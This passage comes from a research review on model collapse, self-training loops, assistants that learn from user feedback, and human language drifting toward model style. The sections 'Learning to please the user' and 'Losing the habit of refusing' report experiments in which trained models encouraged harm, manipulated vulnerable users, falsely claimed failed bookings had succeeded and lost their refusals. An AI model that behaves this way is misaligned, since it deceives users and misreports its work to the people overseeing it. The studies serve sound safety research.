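Guo and colleagues ran the most detailed study of this kind, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. They ran each condition five times for ten generations. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts at a temperature of 0.8, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. They also sorted 50 sentence constructions by how common they were. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its original entropy, while the most common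 quarter had kept 88%.

Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions and sentences that put their topic first ("that film, I loved it"), lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for plain grammatical patterns such as simple transitive sentences. Irregular verb forms dropped by 43% in English. By the third generation the models had replaced "wrung" with "wringed", but they still used "went" in 94% of suitable contexts at the tenth. German and Turkish also became more regular.

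One of the measures rose before it fell. Compositional systematicity is high when sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures, as "Tom sold a bike to Ann" and "The bank sent a letter to the tenant" do. Without any filter, it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A developer who stopped after three rounds would have concluded that self-training was improving the model. The rise also occurred when the loop started from artificially regular text, so it did not come merely from cleaning up messy data.

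The paper also reports that the exponent in Zipf's law fell from 1.07 to 0.82 and treats this as a narrowing of vocabulary. But a lower exponent normally means a flatter distribution, in which rare words make up a larger share of the text, so the drop does not support that interpretation. The counts of constructions are better evidence of tail loss.

### Code models that review their own work

Programs are easier to judge than prose, so code is well suited to testing whether selecting a model's outputs can prevent collapse. Song and colleagues compared no review, fixed outside checks and self-review in four code models over five rounds. In each round, the model trained on 5,000 of its own programs. The outside checks tested whether a program compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. For self-review, the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept the 5,000 it rated highest.

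The table gives the share of attempts that solved problems in HumanEval+, a standard programming benchmark. For each model, it shows the better result from the outside checks and the better result from two kinds of self-review.

| Model | Before the loop | No review | Outside check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
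| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

The results do not consistently support the conclusion by Song's group that stable loops need outside verification. Self-review ended with the highest score for three of the four models, and for StarCoder2 the outside check did worse than no review. On the second main benchmark, MBPP+, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best without any review. The conditions also differed in how strictly they filtered programs. Self-review discarded three out of four, while the compile check on Qwen2.5-Coder discarded only about one in ten in the last round.

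The compile check did increase the share of programs that ran. In the fifth round, about 90% of the programs it admitted from Qwen2.5-Coder ran, compared with 33% without review and 32% with self-review. By this measure self-review had become equivalent to no review, as the theorem on self-confirming judges predicts, although the model's benchmark score was still nearly three times as high with self-review. None of the checks tested whether a program did what the task required, and the study used outside checks in place of human reviewers. The experiment therefore shows that weak outside checks do not stop the decline, but it leaves open whether tests of correctness would.

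### When synthetic data helped

Some loops did better than their starting point, but most of the remedies in the experiments so far only mitigate the damage. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a follow-up by Alemohammad's group, distinguishes mitigation, where later models get worse than the first and then level off, from prevention, where they never fall below the first and preferably improve on it. At the time, the group knew of no approach that achieved prevention in a closed loop without outside knowledge.

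Models can improve when the synthetic data contain something that their own training data lacked. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) studied this in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, using three copies of OPT-350m, a 350-million-parameter model from the same family as the one in the Nature experiment. One copy specialised in a private dataset of science questions, one in school mathematics and one in grade-school science. For 15 generations, the models added their outputs to a common pool, and each trained on 12,500 examples per generation, drawn in varying proportions from the pool, its private data and a shared collection of books.

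With no pool data, a model's loss on another model's speciality was about 3, against about 2 for the specialist. When half of the training data came from the pool, the non-specialist's loss also fell to about 2, so models had gained knowledge from each other without training on each other's private data. The drawback was that the models became alike on each task. When all of the training data came from the pool, the accompanying theory predicts that errors grow from round to round, as in an ordinary replace loop.

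The exchange was useful because real data entered it at two points. Each model kept returning to its own original data, and the outputs it received came from models that had seen different original data. Vu and colleagues also drew the prompts from the private datasets, so the models never had to invent questions. The gain is a one-time transfer of what the group collectively knew, so further rounds add nothing once every model has learned it.

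TinyStories is another case of transfer. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters can write simple but coherent English after training on stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The teacher models had learned far more than the small models could have learned from an ordinary corpus of that size. This does not contradict the Nature result, because the training involves one generation and no loop.

Judging the outputs can also add information. In one condition of the study by Guo's group, a larger model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its sentences were consistent and whether a summary kept its meaning. The loop trained on the top-scoring 70%. Systematicity ended at 0.48, above its starting value of 0.41, and accuracy on a separate test of combining familiar words in new ways rose from 34% to 41%. Without the filter,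 it fell to 21%. Keeping a random 70% gave a systematicity of 0.33, so the improvement came from the judging rather than the smaller volume. A judge from a different model family gave the same result, which makes it less likely that the filter merely favoured text resembling the judge's own. Irregular verbs still disappeared with the filter, at about a third of the rate without it.

The compile check in the code experiment was also independent, so the judge's independence alone does not account for the difference between the two experiments. The passage filter tested whether text worked for a reader, which is much closer to the purpose of writing than compiling is to the purpose of a program.

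### Where experiment and theory agree and differ

The experiments confirm the direction of the main theorems. Discarding real data makes models of text, molecules and images worse, while keeping some of it slows or stops the decline. Training on a growing set of purely synthetic data gives results in between, as the regression formula predicts. Lower sampling temperatures speed up the decline, and rare constructions disappear before common ones.

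The theory does not predict how fast the loss occurred in the study by Guo's group. Finite sampling can explain very little of it. A construction that occurs 100 times in the training set has a better than 99.9% chance of surviving ten rounds of perfect copying, and 50,000 passages probably contain most of the 50 constructions far more often than that. Temperature, in contrast, predicts far more narrowing than the models showed. If every model copied perfectly, ten rounds at a temperature of 0.8 would raise an output's probability from 60% to 99.8%, with alternatives starting at 30% and 10%. The models probably narrowed less because each generation started again from the same pre-trained model, which still contained the original distribution. The theory identifies effects that act in the right direction, but their sizes in a real network have to be measured.

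The decline also took a different shape than the theory predicts. In the regression analysis, error rises steadily with replacement, but nearly all of the molecule model's decline came in one step, and systematicity improved before it fell. In the bell-curve theorem, the spread shrinks to a point, but the image models' outputs clumped together while their overall spread hardly changed. A perfect copier can only lose outputs, but the Nature models added new errors, and Granite-3.3-2B's output became gibberish while its variety score stayed high. Accumulation gave better results than the theorem predicts on stories, where error did not rise, and worse results on faces, where error had no visible ceiling. The story models may have benefited from the extra training steps that come with a growing dataset.

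Liu and Han's results also undermine an assumption in nearly all the proofs, that each generation draws a fresh, independent sample. An ordinary line of code can violate this assumption without anyone noticing.

Scale is the largest gap in these experiments. The biggest text model trained from scratch had 125 million parameters. Guo's group and Liu and Han used larger models, but in their main experiments they restarted from a fixed base model in every generation, which a system that keeps updating the same weights does not do. Song's group kept fine-tuning the current code model from round to round but didn't compare this with a loop that restarted, so we can't tell from that study how much restarting would have helped. Liu and Han made that comparison for one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, using independent seeds. Training each generation on top of the last gave the same variety and perplexity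 at the third generation as restarting did, and both measures stayed level to the fifth. This test covered only one small model and five generations, with 2,100 texts in each.

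## Experiments with assistants that learn from their own service

An assistant that learns while in use keeps updating the same weights and trains only on attempts that a judge accepts. Researchers have usually tested this for one or a few rounds, but Kongsilp ran it for up to 365 simulated days, in 127 runs.

### A shopping assistant that trains every night

Most of the runs used Qwen3 0.6B, a language model with about 600 million parameters. Its task was WebShop, a simulated online shop, reduced to 1,000 products. The model receives a request, such as loafers in a certain size under a certain price, then searches, clicks and buys. Each attempt ends with a purchase or after 15 steps and earns a reward between 0 and 1 for how well the product matches the request. On most mornings the model also took an exam of 50 requests that it never trained on. The exam score is the average reward times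 100, and the untrained model scored 13.

The main difference between runs was the judge. The true-outcome judge accepted any attempt with a reward of at least 0.5, which requires an answer key that no deployed assistant has. A second judge was always given the correct type of the user's verdict. In two other conditions, the model reviewed its own attempts, with or without the user's comment in its prompt. Kongsilp also built a reaction reader, a separate small model trained on tens of thousands of reactions to other assistants and then frozen. It read the user's request and reaction but never the result, and it went through three versions.

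There were two kinds of simulated user. The plain user stated the outcome in a fixed sentence or stayed silent. The realistic user, whose lines came from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, might also thank the assistant for a failed attempt, give a vague reply or move on without a word. The table shows average exam scores.

| Judge | User | Score on day 14 | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain | 63 | 61 on day 365 (one run) |
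| User's verdict, read without error | Plain | 42 | Not tested |
| The model itself, without the user's words | Plain | 27 | Not tested |
| The model itself, with the user's words | Plain | 23 | 5 on day 365 (separate runs) |
| Reaction reader, version 1 | Plain | 40 | Not tested |
| Reaction reader, version 2 | Realistic | 23 | Not tested |
| Reaction reader, version 3 | Realistic | 45 | 15 on day 60 |
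| No training | Plain | 14 | Not tested |

When judged by the true outcome, the model reached 62 within a week and stayed near that level. When it judged itself, it averaged 55 by day 7 without the user's words and 45 with them, but all nine runs scored lower by day 14. In the year-long runs, the model that judged itself with the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6, was back at 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three of the five runs at 0.

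Kongsilp also tried four designs for the adapter, the small add-on that holds everything the model learns. Two designs froze the older adapters every other day to preserve earlier learning. All four still got worse in the second week and ended it between 26 and 38.

Nearly all of these gains and losses concern one skill, finishing a purchase. The untrained model bought something in 19% of exam tasks and usually ran into the 15-step limit. After 14 days with the true outcome as judge, it bought something in 99%. The average reward for a purchase fell from 67 to 63 out of 100, so the model did not get better at choosing products. In the 12 runs that had collapsed by day 14, it bought something in 4% of tasks, so "collapse" in this study means that the assistant almost stopped buying. The study did not measure variety or rare cases, so it cannot show whether the model lost them.

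### Users who thank the assistant for failing

The second version of the reaction reader failed on the first night. In one run, the model bought nothing for a shopper who wanted loafers, and the shopper left with "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader gave this reaction the top score with 92% confidence, and the failed attempt became a lesson. In three of the five runs, the model learned from between one and three such farewells that night. Scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 by the next day and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57 by day 14.

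A rough calculation shows why the first night is so dangerous. The untrained model fails to buy anything in about 80% of attempts, or 24 of the day's 30, and the realistic user politely gives up after about half of those failures. The second reader mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for approval, so it has an 87% chance of accepting at least one of the 12 give-ups. Once the model buys something almost every time, the user rarely gives up, and the same error rate does little harm.

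Failed attempts also counted for more in training because each step was a separate training example. A 15-step failure weighed as much as five three-step purchases. When Kongsilp repeated the experiment with every attempt weighted equally and no training until five lessons had come in, two of the five runs still collapsed.

The third version first decides whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. It mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success. By the same calculation, a run has an 11% chance of learning from such a mistake on its first night, and there is about a 45% chance that this happens in at least one of five runs. One of the five runs did learn from a single give-up that night. Its score fell to 0 and stayed there for 60 days, while the other four scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The third version also missed more real approval,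 recognizing 59% of plain acceptances compared with 70% for the second version.

Kongsilp built the third version after seeing the second one fail, so this improvement is not independent evidence. The third version's labelling guide included a reaction almost identical to the loafer shopper's. A larger model alone does not seem to solve the problem. Qwen3-32B, which labelled the training reactions, classed about half of the politely unhappy ones and half of the sarcastic ones as approval, although it had generated them.

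### Correct lessons that stopped working

Scores in the four surviving runs with the third reader then fell from between 36 and 44 on day 30 to between 9 and 22 on day 60. This is about where self-judging ends up, although only 2% to 10% of these runs' lessons were failures. The true-outcome runs alongside them still averaged 62.

Kongsilp does not know why they faded. There were only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the true-outcome judge. But the five runs with the first reader learned from at most seven lessons in two weeks, and four of them kept most of their gains for those two weeks.

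Repetition is another possible cause, which the study did not test. The nightly replay holds about 40 to 50 shopping lessons, so each lesson stays in it for about three weeks at two new lessons a day, but only about two days at 20 a day. The runs with two new lessons a day therefore trained on each purchase on roughly ten times as many nights, and may have fitted the details of a few purchases too closely. Kongsilp proposes a true-outcome judge that lets through only two lessons a day, which would show whether scarcity alone produces the decline.

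### Customers who cannot see the result

In WebShop the user always knows whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp therefore also used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees. Gemini 3 Flash played the customer. Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters served 30 customers a day for 30 days, with three runs per condition. The models practised on airline and retail tasks, and the exam also included telecom tasks. The table shows the percentage of exam tasks that the larger model completed on day 0 and on day 30.

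| Judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom (never practised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| Reaction reader, version 3 | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |

The reader correctly judged that the customers were sincerely grateful, but they were often thanking an agent that had used the wrong payment method or broken a rule. Only about 20% of the conversations the reader accepted had succeeded. Better reading cannot fix this, because a customer's reaction reflects only what the customer knows.

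The true-outcome judge did not prevent decline here either. All its lessons were correct, but about three quarters came from airline tasks, where the small models succeed most often, even though there were more than twice as many retail practice tasks. The larger model's score across all exam tasks fell from 23% to 13%. Selecting successes had shifted the training data towards what the model could already do, which is the reweighting that curation theory describes. The study had no untrained comparison run on this benchmark and the exams were small, so changes of less than about ten points may be noise, though the fall in telecom was larger than that.

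### How well failed lessons predict the outcome

For 97 of the WebShop runs, Kongsilp compared the share of failed attempts among the lessons of the first 14 days with the exam score on day 14. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that runs with a larger share of failures always scored lower. Without the true-outcome runs, which had no failures and all scored above 60, it was −0.61.

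Part of this correlation is circular, because once a model stops buying, its further lessons can only come from failures. The first night is a cleaner comparison, since every run starts from the same level. Of the 20 runs with a reaction reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night. Six of those seven ended between 0 and 3, and none of the other thirteen did.

The link is weakest in the self-judging runs, where between 17% and 47% of the lessons were failures but that share hardly separated good runs from bad ones. When any judge except the true outcome rejected a WebShop attempt, the model got a second try with a hint and trained on the difference between the two tries. This extra training may also account for some of the gap, and the study had no condition that separated its effect from that of the judges' accuracy.

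The study has one author, whose company paid for it, and most conditions had three to five runs. Both models are tiny by current standards, and a larger one might judge its own work better. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shopping ones. The results are good evidence that a few wrong lessons can ruin a small model that trains every night, but much weaker evidence about whether, or how fast, a large assistant would decline.

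### Gains over two or three updates

Other experiments found steady improvement. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models play two text games without being told the rules. The games were Frozen Lake, in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes a box to a target. After a batch of games, the model reads the records and writes notes on the likely rules and good strategies. A copy of the model then answers with the notes, and the model trains to give the same answers without them. The updated model plays the next batch.

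A 1.7-billion-parameter model's pass rate on Frozen Lake rose from 7.3% to 23.8% with its notes in the prompt, and to 31.1% after training on them. Further rounds brought further gains, and by the third round its answers were about 30% shorter. Its score on an unrelated instruction-following test stayed close to the original level.

Writing notes made a large difference. In Sokoban, a 4-billion-parameter model went from 7.5% to 21.4% when it trained with notes, but only to 7.8% with the raw game records. The model's own notes also helped more than notes from a larger model.

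These results are compatible with Kongsilp's. The game's feedback accurately shows whether a move was legal, hit a wall or reached the goal, so it resembles the true-outcome condition, which held up for a year. The experiment also covers only two or three updates, and even self-judging improved for the first few nights. But Dong and colleagues used 1,280 or 6,400 games per update, as many attempts as the shopping assistant made in about 43 or 213 days. Three updates of that size are therefore not equivalent to three of the shopping assistant's, and nobody has run such large updates for months.

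Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, trained on user comments instead of a game. Their method splits each comment into parts. For example, a user who asked for a short explanation of photosynthesis might reply by pointing out an error, requesting a kitchen analogy and asking for a poem. The correction applies to any good answer, the analogy is a preference for this case, and the poem is a new request. Corrections train one adapter, which changes the model's default behaviour. Preferences train a second adapter, which determines whether an answer still needs adjusting. The method does not train on new requests or unclear remarks.

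The group tested repeated learning by dividing the training tasks of MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated users, into two batches. The model first trained on existing conversations from the first batch. It then answered the tasks in the second batch, a simulated user commented on its answers, and the model trained again. Its score rose after both updates. In the main comparison, which used all the training data, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.2 to 55.9. Two standard training methods that did not split up the comments left it slightly below its starting score.

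Li and colleagues also measured how much more useful the simulated comments were than comments from real users. A language model checked whether the first comment on each task was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific and practical enough to act on. The simulated comments met these criteria in 97.0% of MemoryBench tasks, compared with 50.4% in a collection of conversations with real users. The difference remained when the group matched the two sets by type of task. Learning from the real conversations also produced smaller gains on most measures, and the group tested only a single update on them. Simulated users probably make learning from service look easier than it is.

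### Learning to please the user

Rising satisfaction can also come with worse behaviour. In the best-known experiment on this, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the current model held conversations, other language models rated them as users might, and the model trained on the ratings. Training continued until satisfaction stopped rising.

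The group built four settings in which bad answers could earn good ratings. In the first, users described harmful urges and liked encouragement. In the second, users asked about politics and liked agreement. In the third, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. In the fourth, an undecided user asked whether to try something harmful, and rated the assistant more highly if they tried it and enjoyed it.

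The starting model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, apart from some in the fourth setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. The assistant encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded or tried to talk users out of travelling. The booking setting has the same flaw as the customer-service runs in Kongsilp's study, where the agent lost the ability to do its job. In both, users approve of results they can't check, and the booking assistant learned to hide its failures.

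The group then mixed in users who did not reward harmful answers. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harm in conversations with them and behaved normally with the rest. An average over all users would hardly reveal this. However, the vulnerable users were easier to identify than they would be in real life, because their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot.

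Two remedies worked only in part. Adding safety examples throughout training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The results come from an old, small model with simulated ratings, and the group called the fourth setting unrealistic. They show that a rating can reward harm without anyone intending it, but not how often real users give such ratings.

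### Losing the habit of refusing

In those experiments the ratings rewarded the harm, but Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents that improved on ordinary tasks became less safe as a side effect. They compared publicly released models before and after self-training. One family of models had trained on coding problems it wrote and solved itself, and another model had trained on computer-use tasks chosen to match its recent failures.

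Safety scores fell after self-training in every model that had generated its own training data. The group also repeated the training of two coding models for 200 steps, testing them every ten, and found that the share of safe answers to harmful requests declined gradually. The computer-use agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before self-training, but did neither afterwards. None of these agents trained on requests from real users, and some of the coding models began as base models, which have not had the usual training to refuse. The results therefore suggest that assistants in service might also become less safe, but they do not show how much.

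The same thing happened without any change in weights. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software tasks three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then put these notes in its prompt and asked it to write harmful code. With the notes, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Fewer than half of the requests it no longer refused therefore produced working harmful code.

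In another test, the group gave leading models invented records of past conversations and their ratings, in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The models copied whatever had earned good ratings, even where it was wrong for the new user, and several did so in more than 60% of cases. In the medical example, the records favoured reassurance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Because the researchers wrote the records by hand, the test shows how easily biased records mislead a model, but not how often an agent's own records would be biased.

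### Narrowing through retrieved pages

An assistant's past output can also come back to it through a search engine. Many assistants answer questions by retrieving web pages and adding them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated what happens when some of these pages are articles that the same model wrote earlier.

Each simulation began with one question, such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are, and real pages that ChatGPT or Google had cited for it. In every round the model gave ten answers based on the current pages, then expanded one or more of these into an article, which entered the next round. In the harshest version, which ran for 10 rounds, new articles replaced all the pages every time. In a milder version, which ran for 20 rounds, they replaced one page per round. In the third, which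 ran for 30 rounds, they joined a growing pool that kept the original pages, and a search picked ten passages from it.

For questions about things such as streamers or products, a simulation counted as collapsed when all ten answers named the same ones. For other questions, the answers in every sampled pair had to be paraphrases of each other. By the end, 79.6% of the 1,528 simulations had collapsed, including some with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. About 8% had met the definition in the first round, before any self-written page appeared. In a control without self-written pages, the answers varied only as much as ordinary sampling would produce.

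After five rounds in the Twitch example, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. One had gone from half of the answers to all of them, and another who had appeared often was now in none. When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation, different streamers were left each time. A replace loop behaves the same way when chance determines which outcome remains.

The narrowing was faster than random sampling would explain. After one self-written page replaced one of the five to ten originals, 23% of the questions about named things had already collapsed, compared with 29% when all the pages were self-written. The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, AI-written originals 9.4% and human-written originals 7.4%. Some of this gap is due to quality, since the model's articles answered the question more directly. But among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and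 relevance, the model still cited its own 38.2% of the time and the others 13.3%. It is unclear from the study whether the model favoured its own style or its own opinions.

Keeping the original pages helped only a little. In the largest test of the growing pool, 74% of 742 questions collapsed. In the regression theory, accumulation limits the error because old data keep their full weight. Here, the original pages lost most of their influence because the search engine retrieved only ten passages and picked self-written ones more often than their share of the pool, and the model then cited those more often than their share of the retrieved passages.

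These simulations assume that someone publishes the model's answers as articles every round and that nobody publishes anything else on the question. The authors, who work at the marketing-oriented company Graphite Growth, do not claim that this is already happening on the web. The simulations used most questions only once. Because the model's weights never change, removing the pages it wrote should restore the original variety, which is not true of a model that has trained on them.

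### How the designs compare

| Study | What changes between rounds | Length | What selects or rates the data | Do users change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kongsilp | An adapter | 14 to 365 days | True outcome, user's verdict, the model itself or a reaction reader | No |
| Dong and colleagues | Weights | Two or three updates | The game's reports | No users |
| Li and colleagues | Two adapters | Two updates | The base model, which sorts simulated comments | No |
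| Williams and colleagues | Weights | Until satisfaction levelled off | Simulated ratings | Only within a conversation, in one setting |
| Shao and colleagues | Weights or written notes | Up to 200 training steps, or three rounds of notes | The agent's success on its tasks | No |
| Druck and Smith | Retrieved pages | 10 to 30 rounds | Search, and the model's choice of sources | No users |

The experiments with positive and negative results differ in both length and feedback, so the difference in results can't be attributed entirely to either factor. The gains came from short experiments with truthful or unusually helpful feedback. Only Kongsilp varied the judge while keeping the task the same. When the feedback came from the true outcome, the gains lasted in the shop but not in customer service. A reliable judge therefore seems necessary for lasting improvement, at least in small models,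 but it isn't sufficient if the lessons cover some skills much more than others.

The simulated users had no memory of earlier rounds. The shopper on day 365 asked for the same kinds of products and reacted to the results by the same fixed rule as on day 1, however often the assistant had failed. Real customers would probably stop asking for what the assistant does badly. Its recorded success rate would then rise without any improvement in skill, and even a perfect judge would have no attempts at those tasks to assess, so the assistant could not learn from them.

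## Evidence that people change under a model's influence

The simulated users in the assistant experiments did not change between rounds. Real people may start to write or think differently because of an assistant, and if they do, their messages and ratings no longer fully count as real data.

A model can influence the data its users provide in three ways. Users can send text that the model wrote, such as a pasted draft, which is still synthetic data. They can pick up the model's words and keep using them when they write without its help. Their judgement, opinions or preferences can also shift, which affects both their ratings and their text. A developer may be able to find pasted text by searching the assistant's own logs, but an opinion that the assistant changed looks the same as one the user always had.

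### Text that the model wrote

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts each: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival, and an email asking for leave. For 65 of them, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words whenever they paused, which they could accept with one key. They accepted only 12% of the suggestions, but because the texts were short, the accepted suggestions made up 53% of the characters in the average Indian text and 42% in the average American one.

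The suggestions made the texts more alike. The researchers compared the texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. The effect size was d = 0.44, meaning the two averages differed by 0.44 standard deviations (0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large). A classifier guessed the writer's country correctly 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the leave emails, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Indian writing moved towards American writing more than the reverse.

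Indian participants used a larger share of distinct words with suggestions than without, which brought them level with the Americans. By this measure alone, the assistant made writing more varied, but it also made the two groups harder to tell apart.

The participants who had suggestions never wrote without them afterwards, so the experiment shows that the texts changed but not whether the people did. The amount of borrowed text varies widely between people. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 1,506 Americans, people with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences themselves, wrote 25% together with it and accepted 11.5% whole. About a quarter of them accepted nothing, while a tenth took more than three quarters of their post from the model. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research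 in which students who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt generated text wholesale. Borrowed text may therefore replace much more of the writing of some groups than of others.

In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), a language model rewrote research abstracts. The rewriting weakened traces of the writers' native languages more than the arrival of language models had weakened them in published abstracts. The result is an upper bound on the effect in practice, because researchers seldom let a model rewrite everything.

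### Words that people go on using

Speech is a better place than writing to look for changed habits, because nobody can paste a model's text into a spontaneous conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied podcasts, and a later revision follows them to April 2026. The researchers kept 824,634 episodes that appeared to be unscripted, about 737,000 hours. To find the words that ChatGPT overuses, they had OpenAI's models edit texts by people and counted which words became more common. "Delve" ranked at or near the top.

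Word use also changes for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, so the group used a method called synthetic control to estimate how often people would have said each word without it. For each word, they took other words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor avoids, and weighted them so that their combined frequency tracked the word's as closely as possible before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their combined frequency after the release, with the same weights, is the estimate.

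In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" was 44% above the estimate 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). It was about 30% above the estimate in education and business podcasts, although the education result could be chance (p = 0.06). It was 9% above in a sample of all topics and slightly below in sports.

Two further checks make it less likely that the words spread as a fashion. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT overuses most, 28 became more frequent after its release, and words further down the ranking rose less. When the group repeated the analysis with earlier dates in place of the release date, the top words showed no rise. Individual words could still have spread for other reasons, but a fashion would be unlikely to match both the ranking and the release date.

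Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024. By the last six months of the data, it had fallen 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the sample of all topics. By then the word had become known as a sign of AI text, and newer GPT models also used it less, so we can't tell from the podcasts which of the two caused the fall. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. In the email model, users always moved towards the assistant's habits, but people may also drop a habit when they notice where it came from.

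The podcast data do not show who used ChatGPT. Some speakers may have picked up the words from colleagues or articles instead. If non-users have changed too, a developer who compares them with users will underestimate the model's influence. Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor against model collapse. That goes further than their evidence, which covers a few dozen words and shows no decline in the words that ChatGPT avoids.

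Their experiment with 496 native English speakers used random assignment, which rules out fashion as an explanation. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, compared with 61% and 17% during the game. Only 15 people noticed the pattern. The effect is about as large as the effect two people have on each other in conversation. The experiment did not test whether it lasts longer than one session.

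Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared writing and speech among machine learning researchers, using more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 conference talks. Words typical of language models, such as "significant", became more frequent in both, but the effect on speech was only beginning to appear. Speakers often write such talks beforehand, so some of the change in speech may come from reading generated text aloud.

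### Whether writing has become more alike

In experiments, help from a model usually makes people's writing more similar, which is a broader change than adopting a few new words. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, reviews several of these experiments. In one, people who received ideas from a model wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike. In another, brainstorming groups converged, although each member felt more productive. The paper describes these results as partial support for the claim that language models make writing more uniform.

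Researchers studying public forums have to compare texts from before and after ChatGPT, and other changes over the same period can look like its influence. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservatives' comments on Reddit had become more alike after late 2022. The finding rested on the average similarity between embeddings, and the embeddings Liu had used turned out to be sensitive to text length. When Liu and Shu cut the same comments to 10 words and then to 150, the longer versions had a higher average similarity (0.968 against 0.904). That difference is eight times the change Liu reported.

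Conservatives' comments shrank from 109 words on average in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. As the comments got shorter, they looked more varied, and when the shrinking stopped, just as ChatGPT appeared, they seemed to start becoming more uniform. To check whether length explained this, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length from any group or month. These placebo comments reproduced 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals. Placebos also reproduced an apparent rise in similarity after ChatGPT among 575,000 answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. After correcting for length, Liu and Shu found that the two political groups had become more alike between 2019 and 2022 and had stopped converging before ChatGPT. Length is less likely to explain the results of Agarwal and colleagues, because the essays in their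 study were of similar length in all groups.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined programs that people submitted to contests on the data science site Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. The text of the code became more alike, but Burtch found no evidence that approaches to the problems did. For example, more contestants used 42 as the starting number for random generators, an old programmers' joke that language models probably reinforced. Much of the code may have been pasted, so its growing similarity is weak evidence that people's habits changed. Sourati and others studied 880,000 texts and found that writing had become more uniform and less complex while its core content stayed the same, a result the CHI review also summarises. Both results resemble those of the training loops on story writing, where synthetic data changed form more than content.

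### Judgement that drifts towards a biased model

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

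The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. If a picture gives little information about the label, a network can improve its accuracy by choosing the more common label more often. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels, of which 53% were "more sad", it gave that answer every time. When the labels were correct apart from a 3% shift towards "more sad", its bias stayed at 3%.

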